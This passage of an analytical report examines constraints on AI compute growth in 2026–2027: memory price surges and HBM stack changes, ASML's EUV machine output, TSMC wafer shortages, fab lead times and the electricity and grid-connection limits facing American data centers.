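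Memory makers have since looked for space in existing fabs. Micron bought one in Taiwan from a company that made older types of chip, and SK Hynix and Samsung are increasing output from the fabs they already have. They can't take over spare logic fabs quickly, because making DRAM requires different machines.

### Prices in 2026

TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by a record 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026. By the fourth quarter, the expected quarterly rise had slowed to 10% to 15%. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) reports that server memory prices rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and projects a further rise of about 270% in 2026. Together, these increases would raise the price about sixfold in eighteen months.

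The industry's revenue grew nearly as much. Worldwide DRAM sales were $53.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), and more than $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). Both figures come from TrendForce. With no major new fabs, the makers can't have shipped nearly 3.6 times as much memory, so most of the extra revenue must have come from higher prices.

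HBM prices rose later than ordinary memory prices because buyers negotiate them once a year. As a result, in early 2026 a wafer of ordinary server memory began to earn more than a wafer of HBM, even though HBM is harder to make. The makers could then threaten to move wafers back to ordinary memory unless AI companies paid more. In November, TrendForce forecast that the average price of HBM would rise 122% in 2027, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*).

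AI companies can afford the higher memory prices. The 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of memory on a B300 would cost about $3,850 at the 2026 average price and $8,500 at the 2027 average. Nvidia was already selling its flagship chips for $34,000 in 2022, and a buyer who can earn several times the cost of a chip will pay the extra $4,700.

Along with HBM, demand for server memory modules helped make ordinary memory scarce. TrendForce estimates that HBM and RDIMMs, the standard memory modules for servers, would together take 51% of all DRAM bits in 2026. HBM accounts for about 9%, which leaves roughly 42% for RDIMMs. Some of these modules go into servers unrelated to AI, but AI agents are a growing source of demand. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) explains that agents need ordinary processors to schedule their work and prepare data. Each of these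 processors needs its own memory. AI servers used to have one ordinary processor for every eight AI processors, but new designs often have one for every four, and Nvidia's 72-processor rack has one for every two.

TrendForce's forecast that memory will account for 68% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2027 looks too high. The firm expects memory's share to be 47% in 2026 and total spending to grow by 50% the following year. For every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $53 would go to everything except memory. In 2027 they would spend $150, of which only $48 would go to everything else. Spending on buildings, power, networks and logic would therefore fall by about a tenth in a year when TrendForce expects shipments of AI chips to rise by 54%. Patel put memory's share at about 30% in early 2026, though it is probably higher now because prices have risen a great deal since then.

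### Thinner stacks

If chip designers can't get enough memory, they can put less of it on each chip. Nvidia had planned to use twelve-layer memory stacks in Rubin Ultra, its next major processor. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that since the third quarter of 2026 Nvidia has also been considering eight-layer stacks and an older version of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia has also halved the ordinary memory on some of its modules.

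A supply of 12,000 good memory dies makes 1,000 twelve-layer stacks or 1,500 eight-layer ones, so switching to eight layers lets the same supply equip 50% more processors. Each processor loses a third of its memory capacity but keeps its bandwidth, because the number of data lines doesn't depend on the stack's height. Eight-layer memory costs about 10% to 20% more per gigabyte, according to 박 (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*, because every stack needs a base die regardless of height. TrendForce expects eight-layer stacks to overtake twelve-layer ones in the second half of 2027.

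Thinner stacks therefore allow the same amount of memory to supply more chips. TrendForce expects makers to ship 50% to 60% more HBM, measured in bits, in 2027. If every designer switched from twelve layers to eight, that memory would be enough for more than twice as many processors as in 2026. Packaging might then become the limit again, since TrendForce expects capacity for CoWoS and similar processes to grow by only 83% by the end of 2027. The research firm Omdia reported in August 2026 that TSMC's advanced packaging lines were already full, according to the Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says*.

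Counts of H100-equivalents don't account for memory capacity. A processor with a third less memory has the same rating as before, but it has less room for the KV caches of long-running agents, and a large model may need to be split across more processors. If designers do cut memory, total compute measured in H100-equivalents will rise faster in 2027 than the amount of useful work the chips can do.

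### Phones and PCs

Phone and PC makers buy memory from the same three companies and earn much less from each gigabyte. Patel estimates that the cost to Apple of the 12 gigabytes of memory in an iPhone tripled from about $50 to about $150. Storage chips have become more expensive too, which brings the total increase to around $150 per phone.

Apple can absorb some of that or add it to the price of a $1,000 phone. Makers of cheap phones have less room to do either. If a $200 phone has 6 gigabytes of memory and the price per gigabyte rises from $3.50 to $12, the phone costs $51 more to make, about a quarter of its selling price. Patel's analysts in Asia reported that Xiaomi and Oppo were cutting production of low-end and mid-range phones by half.

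Patel also predicted that the whole market would fall from about 1.1 billion phones a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. TrendForce's November forecast is much milder, with smartphones down 7.8% in 2027 and laptops down 10.6%. It is probably the better guide because it was made eight months later, when most of the price increases were already known. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports, citing TrendForce's research, that phone production was still shrinking in the fourth quarter of 2026. Some PC brands were considering a return to GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, to save money.

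Buyers of expensive devices will notice the shortage less. Omdia finds that the price gap between mid-range and premium phones has narrowed, which encourages people to choose premium ones, and warns that phones and PCs may stay on older processors for longer than planned. People who can no longer afford a cheap phone lose the most. The memory those phones would have used goes to data centers, but the amount is smaller than the drop in phone sales suggests because cheap phones use little memory.

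### Whether the boom will end in overcapacity

Many booms in the memory industry have ended in gluts. To see how, suppose customers want 130 units of memory and the industry can make 100. Three manufacturers see the high prices, and each builds enough capacity to fill the whole 30-unit gap. Two years later the industry can make 190 units, which is too many unless demand has grown by 46%. The manufacturers have already paid for the fabs, so they keep running them as long as the price covers materials and labor, and prices can fall far below the level needed to recover the cost of building them.

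The conditions for a glut are in place. All three makers have new fabs on the way, and TrendForce expects production there to ramp up in the second half of 2027. Some of today's demand also comes from fear of running out. PC makers kept buying aggressively in late 2026, despite weak sales, because they expected tighter supply in 2027. If the fear passes, they can stop ordering and use their stock. HBM also has few buyers. TrendForce expects Nvidia to account for 42% of demand in 2027 and Google for 31%, so a change of plan at either could leave the makers with a lot of unsold memory. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, includes future overcapacity among the risks.

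Price growth is already slowing. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecasts for ordinary DRAM: increases of 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% to 8% in the second, and 0% to 5% in each of the last two. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects prices to stabilize around the middle of the year. Compounded, TrendForce's forecasts would still leave prices 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026, on top of the sixfold rise.

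Those who expect the shortage to last point out that customers have made longer commitments than in past booms. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October 2026, mostly because of multi-year memory purchases. American cloud companies have also signed multi-year agreements, and price ceilings in such agreements now cover nearly half of all purchases. These orders let manufacturers add capacity without relying on next quarter's price. The agreements are less convincing as evidence that demand will last, because customers in trouble tend to renegotiate and guaranteed sales encourage the expansion that leads to a glut.

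A stronger argument concerns the memory itself. HBM takes about three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, and its share of wafers is projected to grow from 22% at the end of 2026 to 30% a year later. Each shift toward HBM reduces the total number of bits the industry produces, so part of the new capacity will only make up for that loss. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to increase their combined die-stacking capacity by about 42% by the end of 2027, which is slower than the expected growth in either AI chips or packaging. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned in September that the shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*).

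The shortage will very likely continue through most of 2027, because the fabs that could end it won't be in full production sooner. From 2028, it depends on demand for AI. If demand from agents keeps growing as it did in 2026, customers will buy everything the new fabs can make as they open. If it slows even moderately, three companies will have finished expensive factories at the same time and will have more capacity than they can sell. Forecasters don't have a good record on this, since TrendForce expected an HBM price war only months before the largest price rise in the industry's history.

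A memory glut would make AI chips cheaper and help phone buyers, but it wouldn't necessarily end competition for compute, because a shortage of logic chips or electricity could still limit how many AI chips can run. The glut could also be brief. After their losses in 2023, memory makers stopped building new capacity, which is a large part of why memory was scarce three years later. Memory would stay plentiful only if they kept building through the next bad year, or if their customers paid them to.

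## Lithography machines and the limit on chip output

TSMC and the memory makers depend on ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for their most advanced products, so ASML's output limits how fast the industry can grow. In March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that EUV machines would become the main constraint on AI compute by 2028 or 2029.

### What an EUV machine does

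A lithography machine uses light to copy a circuit's pattern from a plate, called a mask, onto the wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer details. The older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometer light, and EUV machines use 13.5-nanometer light. A fab can print fine details with DUV by splitting one layer into several coarser exposures, but this technique, called multi-patterning, takes more steps and leaves more room for error.

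The main logic dies in Nvidia's Rubin chips come from 3-nanometer wafers. ("3-nanometer" names a manufacturing generation and no longer measures anything on the chip.) Each of these wafers goes through lithography about 70 times, and about 20 of those passes need EUV.

To make EUV light, the machine drops tiny beads of molten tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread the bead into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off the light. Glass absorbs EUV, so the machine steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Patel counts about 18 mirrors per machine, each coated with many extremely thin layers. A small flaw in a mirror's coating or curve can ruin the image.

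The mask and the wafer sit on separate stages that sweep in opposite directions, accelerating at about nine times the force of gravity, while the light exposes an area of 26 by 33 millimeters. The stages then stop, shift to the next area and repeat the sweep. Each layer has to line up with the ones below it to within about 3 nanometers, so every moving part has to be more accurate than that.

### Why ASML can't quickly make more

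ASML's suppliers are specialized and spread out. Cymer, a company ASML owns, makes the light source in San Diego. The mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. Patel says more than ten thousand suppliers contribute in some way. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, then reassembles and retests it. The whole process takes many months.

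Production of the mirrors is especially hard to scale. The main supplier, the German company Carl Zeiss, needs to make only about 1,200 a year, at 18 per machine. Patel calls the work artisanal and guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people doing it, all highly specialized. ASML can't build a machine without the right optics. According to Benzinga's transcript, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told investors that the company would stop making an older model around the end of 2026 because there would be no more Zeiss optics for it.

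A higher price wouldn't produce more machines soon, but it would show how scarce they are. An EUV machine costs $300 million to $400 million, and Patel thinks anyone who persuaded ASML to sell them one could later resell it for over $1 billion. If he is right, ASML charges far less than buyers would pay and allocates its machines by queue. But Hsiao (2026) reports in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* that ASML was planning to raise prices across its equipment despite resistance from TSMC, its largest customer.

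### From 55,000 wafers to 200 gigawatts

Patel's prediction rests on an estimate of how many EUV machines it takes to make a gigawatt of Rubin chips:

- A gigawatt needs about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.
- The 3-nanometer wafers need 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million in all.
- The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million passes.
- A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year (75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours).
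- 2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5.

He doesn't explain how the remaining 900,000 passes divide between the other two kinds of wafer. If the 5-nanometer wafers also need 20 passes each, they account for 120,000, which leaves between four and five passes for each memory wafer.

The 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion and can make enough chips each year for another gigawatt of data centers. Patel estimates that building one gigawatt costs around $50 billion.

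He estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines, and that ASML would add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and gradually more until it reached about 100 a year in 2030. That gives roughly 700 machines by the end of the decade. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, they could make chips for 200 gigawatts of new capacity each year. Sam Altman wants 52 gigawatts a year, about a quarter of that. Not all of that capacity could go to AI, because phones, PCs and ordinary servers also need chips made with EUV.

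### Checking the estimate

Patel's firm sells this kind of analysis and benefits from forecasts of a shortage, but his count of machines is fairly close to ASML's own plans. In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it would have capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines that year, planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company could do this in its existing clean rooms.

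ASML may therefore pass Dylan Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. In a later interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he still thought 100 machines a year was roughly right for 2030, but that now looks too low. Higher output would take years to change the total much, because so many machines are already in use. If ASML makes 110 a year from 2028 to 2030, chipmakers will have 730 to 780 machines, at most 11% more than he assumed.

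The speed of the machines matters more. Dassen said that making 30% more machines in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity because the newer models are faster, and that upgrading machines already in use would add more. Patel left such gains out to keep the calculation simple. His figure of 75 wafers an hour is also well below ASML's specification of about 220 for its NXE:3800E. That specification is based on a smaller dose of light than the finest layers need, so fabs get less in practice, but there may be room for improvement.

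The table shows how many gigawatts of chips 700 machines could make each year at different speeds and with different shares of machine time going to AI.

| Wafers per hour | All for AI | Half for AI | A quarter for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 100 | 267 | 133 | 67 |
| 150 | 400 | 200 | 100 |

At Patel's speed and with half the machine time, OpenAI's 52 gigawatts would take more than half of the world's new AI chips. If machines were twice as fast, the same 52 gigawatts would take about a quarter. The 200-gigawatt limit is therefore quite uncertain. But if AI gets only a quarter of the machine time, the output in every row of the table is far too low for several companies to each build a gigawatt a week.

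Growing use of EUV in memory would lower the limit. ASML told investors that memory makers are replacing multi-patterning with single EUV exposures. If each memory wafer needed eight EUV passes, a gigawatt would take about 2.6 million passes and 4.4 machines. At that rate, 700 machines could supply only about 160 gigawatts a year.

EUV machines probably weren't the tightest limit in 2026. In the later interview, Patel estimated that the world would add 30 gigawatts that year, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028. Using his formula and ASML's plans, the machines in service could make chips for about 88 gigawatts in 2026 and 137 in 2028. AI would then be using a third of their time in 2026 and half in 2028. (Patel's gigawatts may cover more than Epoch AI's, whose data imply that only about 34 gigawatts of AI computing equipment were running in late 2026. If Epoch's count is the right one to use,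 AI's share of machine time is smaller.)

### Growth that comes from taking other products' wafers

AI's share of chip production can't rise forever. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Dylan Patel (they aren't related), estimates that AI compute has been growing about threefold a year, and divides that growth into three factors:

- Better chips increase it 1.4-fold.
- New fabs increase it 1.2-fold, and the supply of EUV machines limits this factor until at least 2030.
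- AI companies increase it 1.8-fold by taking advanced wafers that would otherwise have gone into other products.

These three factors multiply to 3.02. He expects AI's share of 3-nanometer wafers to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. Another 1.8-fold increase would take the share from 60% to 108%, so that factor has to shrink. The table shows total growth if the other two factors stay the same.

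| AI's share of 3-nanometer wafers | Growth from taking wafers | Total growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 1.8-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Rises from 60% to 86% | 1.43-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Rises from 86% to 100% | 1.16-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Stays at 100% | none | 1.7-fold |

At threefold a year, compute grows tenfold in about two years. At 1.7-fold, it takes more than four.

These are rough numbers from a blog post that Dwarkesh Patel gave himself two hours to write, and the wafers may last somewhat longer than he suggests. Apple is moving from 3-nanometer to 2-nanometer chips, and AI chips will eventually follow, so AI companies can outbid phone makers for 2-nanometer wafers too. Part of the rise in AI's share of 3-nanometer wafers also comes from Nvidia moving to that process from an older one, which frees some capacity on the older process for other chips.

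The factor for new fabs may also be slightly low. ASML's plans imply that the number of EUV machines in service will grow by about 25% a year through 2028, and the new machines will be faster. Raising the factor to 1.3 still gives growth of only about 1.8-fold a year once AI has taken all the wafers.

AI is unlikely to get every wafer. Dylan Patel says TSMC prefers to give capacity to ordinary processors because it expects demand for them to be steadier than demand for AI chips. People will also keep buying phones, whose chips need wafers too.

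### TSMC runs short of wafers and tools

TSMC's statements became steadily more pessimistic during 2026. In June its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" and that TSMC was speeding up its expansion (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He blamed shortages of power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream supplies (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*). By July the shortage was pushing orders to other chipmakers and packaging firms (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*).

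TSMC responded by ordering more equipment. *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* (Tom's Hardware) puts the company's 2026 capital spending at close to $64 billion. Dwarkesh Patel says TSMC spent about $100 billion over the previous three years.

At the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth fab in Arizona in early December, Wei told customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you" (TechSpot, *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML*, 2026). He joked that TSMC had invited its equipment suppliers because "they did not give us enough tools", then pointed out executives from ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the audience and told customers to remember their faces.

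Wei has an interest in blaming his suppliers, and TSMC was slow to order. But ASML had admitted to a shortage two months earlier. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) quotes Fouquet saying that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers". By then, ASML was looking for ways to raise its 2028 capacity by more than 30% and had started building a second large campus in Eindhoven.

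Applied Materials and Lam Research make machines that deposit and etch the layers of a chip. A fab with all its EUV machines still can't produce wafers if these machines arrive late, so Patel's calculation may leave out a limit that TSMC has already reached.

### How forecasts of demand shrink along the supply chain

Making more chips looks very profitable. In the later interview, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a $6 billion investment in fabs buys enough capacity to make chips for a gigawatt of data centers every year. He assumed that each gigawatt brings in $100 billion a year. Over five years, the first gigawatt would earn revenue for all five, the second for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years and $1.5 trillion. He asked why nobody simply pays for more mirrors.

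His revenue figure is high. Dylan Patel says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 billion a year per gigawatt on the chips that serve its customers, but OpenAI's revenue through 2025 was about $10 billion per gigawatt of total compute. At OpenAI's rate, the five gigawatts would bring in $150 billion over the five years, less than the data centers cost to build. Suppliers had good reason to be cautious given OpenAI's 2025 revenue, though they have much better reason to expand given Anthropic's more recent figures.

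Forecasts of demand also shrink as they pass from one company to the next. Dylan Patel says that when OpenAI and Anthropic know they need a certain amount, Nvidia plans for slightly less, and companies further down the supply chain may plan for half. Suppose AI companies need chips for 100 gigawatts, and each supplier plans for 80% of what its customer predicts. Nvidia then plans for 80 gigawatts, TSMC for 64, ASML for 51 and Zeiss for 41.

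Like the memory makers, these suppliers distrust forecasts because they have been through busts. In a shortage, customers often order more than they need, then cancel when supply improves. Economists call this the bullwhip effect, because small changes in what consumers buy can become large swings in orders further up the supply chain. A supplier that expands too slowly only misses some sales, while one that builds a factory for orders that are later cancelled may go bankrupt.

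The companies do eventually respond. When Google suddenly increased its chip orders in 2025, it had to explain to TSMC why it needed so many. It soon asked for more, and TSMC said it was sold out and could add perhaps 5% to 10% for 2026. Early in 2026, Zeiss didn't expect to have to make enough mirrors for 100 EUV machines a year, but it had accepted that figure by the time of Patel's later interview. In July, Dassen said that 85 machines was a fair balance of supply and demand for 2027, but three months later Fouquet said that number wouldn't be enough.

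Some chipmakers are now interested in ordering machines for 2029 and even 2030. Such orders would give ASML and Zeiss a reason to expand before the shortage gets worse.

### Longer waits for larger projects

In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that growth in compute would slow because bigger projects take longer. It estimated the lead time, from planning a project to putting it to use, at different levels of investment:

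| What the AI company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

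Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. For example, upgrading a fab takes about two years because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver equipment, which the fab then has to install and get working well.

The argument also depends on Epoch's expectation that investors will scale up in steps and see whether each step pays off before they fund the next, so the delays accumulate. Three tenfold increases in a row take six years if each takes two years, but nine if they take two, three and four years. Epoch calculated that OpenAI's stock of compute, then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, would reach $1 trillion around 2030 if that trend continued, but only around 2035 with longer lead times.

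Epoch acknowledges the effect could be less than half as large. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years, and a government with enough money could build even faster. The forecast also covers a company's total compute, so the largest training runs could keep growing for a year or two if the company gave them a larger share.

The predicted slowdown hadn't clearly begun by late 2026. Total AI capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI went from 2 gigawatts to more than 5 during 2026. Investors were also less willing to wait than Epoch assumed. In 2026 Google paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, long before it could know what the data centers they would power would earn.

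Paying early lets a company overlap the steps, but it can't make a fab quicker to build. Chip output in 2030 depends largely on fabs started by 2027 and machines ordered by 2028. If those orders are too small, spending more in 2030 can't make up the shortfall that year.

### Older fabs and brighter light

TSMC and others could make AI chips in older fabs, which don't rely on EUV. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip from 2020, does about 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while the newer B100 does slightly over 1,000 trillion. Some of that improvement came from better design, which engineers could apply to older processes. He suggested that 7-nanometer fabs might supply another 50 to 100 gigawatts of chips.

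Dylan Patel answered that this comparison leaves out the time it takes to move data. A large model runs on many chips at once, and DeepSeek spread one across 160. Data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, between nearby chips at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. Older processes fit less computing onto each chip, so more of the data has to travel over the slower connections. On two open models running at 100 tokens a second, he says, Nvidia's Blackwell chips outperform the previous generation, Hopper, by about 20 times, which is much more than the difference in their arithmetic speeds.

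But Hopper and Blackwell come from the same process generation, as he also notes, so a finer process can't explain that gap. It came from better networking and packaging, and Nvidia could bring some of those improvements to a new 7-nanometer chip. He agrees that companies may turn to older fabs if compute becomes valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity. But they would have to take wafers from other customers, and building more of these fabs would again mean waiting for machines from ASML, which planned to make about 130 of its most advanced DUV machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027.

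Faster EUV machines look more promising. ASML is working to raise the power of its light source from about 500 watts to 1,000, according to Dylan Patel. Brighter light exposes each wafer faster, but the stages still need time to move. If exposure takes half the time a wafer spends in the machine, doubling the power lets the machine process a third more wafers. That would raise Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour to 100, and 700 machines could then support 267 gigawatts instead of 200. Some engineers want to replace the tin droplets with a particle accelerator, which could be brighter still. A brighter light source wouldn't increase the supply of mirrors, but it would allow each set to be used for more wafers.

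ASML's newest machines, called High-NA EUV, print finer details and can replace several ordinary exposures with one. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel now uses High-NA EUV for some layers of a processor it mass-produces. An analyst on ASML's July call said TSMC had called the machines too expensive. Fouquet replied that they will save money once they are as reliable as the current ones. They may therefore not relieve the shortage for some years.

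A second manufacturer of EUV machines would help more, but Dylan Patel doesn't expect one soon. He thinks China will have working machines by 2030 without being able to make many of them. ASML needed five to seven years to get from working machines to mass production.

### Musk's Terafab and the cost of a bigger supply chain

Elon Musk wants to build his own fab, the Terafab, to avoid depending on other companies' fabs. It would eventually process a million wafers a month. Dylan Patel says no company makes that many wafers on a single process. Memory makers may reach a million a month in total, but not in one fab.

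Musk would still have to buy EUV machines from ASML. If each wafer needs 20 passes and a machine can do about 49,000 passes a month, making a million wafers a month would take about 400 machines. That is more than all the world's chipmakers had at the start of 2026, and more than ASML is likely to make from 2026 through 2029 if its output levels off at 110 a year. At $300 million to $400 million each, the EUV machines alone would cost $120 billion to $160 billion.

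The whole project would cost far more. Musk has said he wants to put 100 gigawatts of computing into space each year by 2028 or 2029. Dwarkesh Patel puts the cost of fabs, including those for memory, at $6 billion per gigawatt of yearly output, so fabs for that many chips would cost about $600 billion. They would need about 350 EUV machines, and ASML's capacity for 2027 was nearly sold out by July 2026.

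A smaller Terafab is more realistic. At 50,000 wafers a month, it would need about 20 EUV machines and could make enough logic dies for 11 gigawatts a year. Musk would still need a working 3-nanometer process, or a partner that has one. As long as ASML sells every machine it makes, those 20 would otherwise have gone to other companies, so Musk would get more chips but world output wouldn't rise unless his order persuaded ASML and Zeiss to expand.

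Somebody could also pay the suppliers directly. Dylan Patel thinks $10 billion for Zeiss would make a difference, though every other company in the supply chain would have to expand too. He doesn't expect this in the next few years because money is short. AI companies' revenue is far below the roughly $2 trillion the industry plans to invest in 2027. That reason isn't convincing, since $10 billion is only half a percent of the planned investment. A bigger obstacle is that whoever pays for the mirrors would share the benefit with every competitor that buys ASML's machines.

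Chipmakers solved this problem before, in 2012, when Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and helped pay to develop EUV. A similar agreement could raise output well above 110 machines a year, but Zeiss would have to train people and build workshops first, so most of the extra machines would probably arrive after 2030.

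## Electricity for data centers

Chip buyers need buildings with enough electricity to run their chips. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast with Sam Altman that this had become his biggest problem. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* quotes him as saying that a company that can't build fast enough near a source of power may end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in." According to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*, he said he had enough chips but lacked "warm shells", or data center buildings that already have power.

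Warm shells, which are data center buildings ready for chips to be installed, can be scarce even when electricity is not. A new data center needs power plants in the region that can generate enough electricity even on the hottest afternoon of the year, lines and transformers that can deliver it by the time the chips arrive, and official permission to build all this. People often cite evidence about one of these limits as if it settled the others.

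### Spare capacity on the American grid

Over 70% of AI data centers are in the United States, by Dylan Patel's estimate, so most research concerns American grids. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* puts spare generating capacity at about 70 gigawatts when supply is tightest. Developers have asked for about 85 gigawatts for new data centers by 2030, which would take about 100 gigawatts of capacity, including a safety margin for the grid. That leaves a gap of about 30 gigawatts, and much of the spare capacity is in regions where few developers want to build.

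Outside those hours, far more capacity sits idle. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the grid could free 76 gigawatts if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down at peak times. This cut equals the electricity they use in 22 hours at full power, or 44 hours at half power. A Duke University report, cited in an article from the think tank CFR, similarly finds that about 100 gigawatts could be freed without new power plants or lines. On current trends, American AI data centers would need about that much in 2030. Ostrovsky points out that operators would already be doing this if it were easy, and the technical problems are still considerable.

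PJM, the largest American grid operator, couldn't buy as much future generating capacity in 2025 as it expected to need, and the Texas operator, ERCOT, forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Nationally, planned power plants look sufficient on paper, though data centers could absorb nearly half of the new capacity, according to the insurer Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow*.

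Much depends on which forecast of demand is right. Allianz expects all data centers to use about 9% of American electricity in 2030. Ostrovsky's forecast of 100 gigawatts for AI alone would be roughly twice that share if the sites ran at full power. Announced projects don't show which forecast is right because, as Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026*, an announcement is only a claim on power, equipment and political permission.

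### Waiting for a connection

A large data center can overload lines and transformers far from its own site. Before connecting one, the grid operator simulates the grid at peak demand to find which parts need upgrading. The developer sees the bill and decides whether to continue. If the developer continues, the operator works out the physical connection, the two sign an agreement, and the utility starts building. New power plants go through a similar process in a separate queue. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

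Operators take requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for them. Developers therefore file requests for projects they may never build, sometimes for the same project in several places, and they have withdrawn 72% of all requests since 2000. Each withdrawal can disrupt the projects behind it. For example, if a speculative project reserves all 500 megawatts available on a line, the next developer gets a bill for a new line. If the speculative project then drops out, the old line has room again, and the operator has to redo the next developer's study.

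In October 2025, data centers with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts were waiting to connect in Texas, where total demand has never exceeded 85.9 gigawatts. Most will probably never be built. If 72% of that demand drops out, about 40 gigawatts will remain, nearly half of the state's record demand.

The utility then needs equipment. Transformers, which change the voltage of the current, are a particular problem because manufacturers make the large ones to order and skilled workers are scarce. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, collect the lead times for these and other parts of a project:

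| What the developer or utility needs | Time |
|---|---|
| Large transformer, North America | Over 2 years on average, up to 5 |
| Large gas turbine (about 50 megawatts or more) | 2 to 3 years or more |
| On-site power, United States | 1 to 2 years |
| Whole data center, United Arab Emirates | 22 months |
| Whole data center, United States | 24 months |
| Whole data center, United Kingdom | 34 months |
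| Whole data center, Germany | 42 months |

The times for whole data centers are measured from project approval to the first working chips. They are rough medians that include sites with their own generators, so the American figure is shorter than many waits for a grid connection. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* gives the largest gap, with one year for a data center and perhaps ten for the power infrastructure that supplies it.

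Better rules could shorten the wait to connect to the grid without new equipment. Works in Progress proposes that developers bid for faster studies, so that serious projects could pay to pass speculative ones. Texas already connects power plants before the utility has finished upgrading the lines, if the plants agree to cut output when the lines are full. This is a large part of why projects move through its queue faster than anywhere else in the country.

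### Generating power on site

xAI didn't wait. When its first Colossus data center opened in Memphis in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power, because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. It can bring a site into operation a year or more sooner. By September 2026, grid delays were leading other operators to do the same, as Saxena (2026) reports in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*.

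Buyers now have to wait for turbines too. GE Vernova, one of the three companies that make the large, efficient kind, has sold its whole output through 2028. Patel thinks this matters little because developers can instead buy turbines derived from aircraft engines, piston engines like those in trucks, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. The cloud company Nebius is running ship engines to power a Microsoft data center in New Jersey. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment alone, which have hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centers. It expects about half of the capacity added near the end of the decade to be behind the meter.

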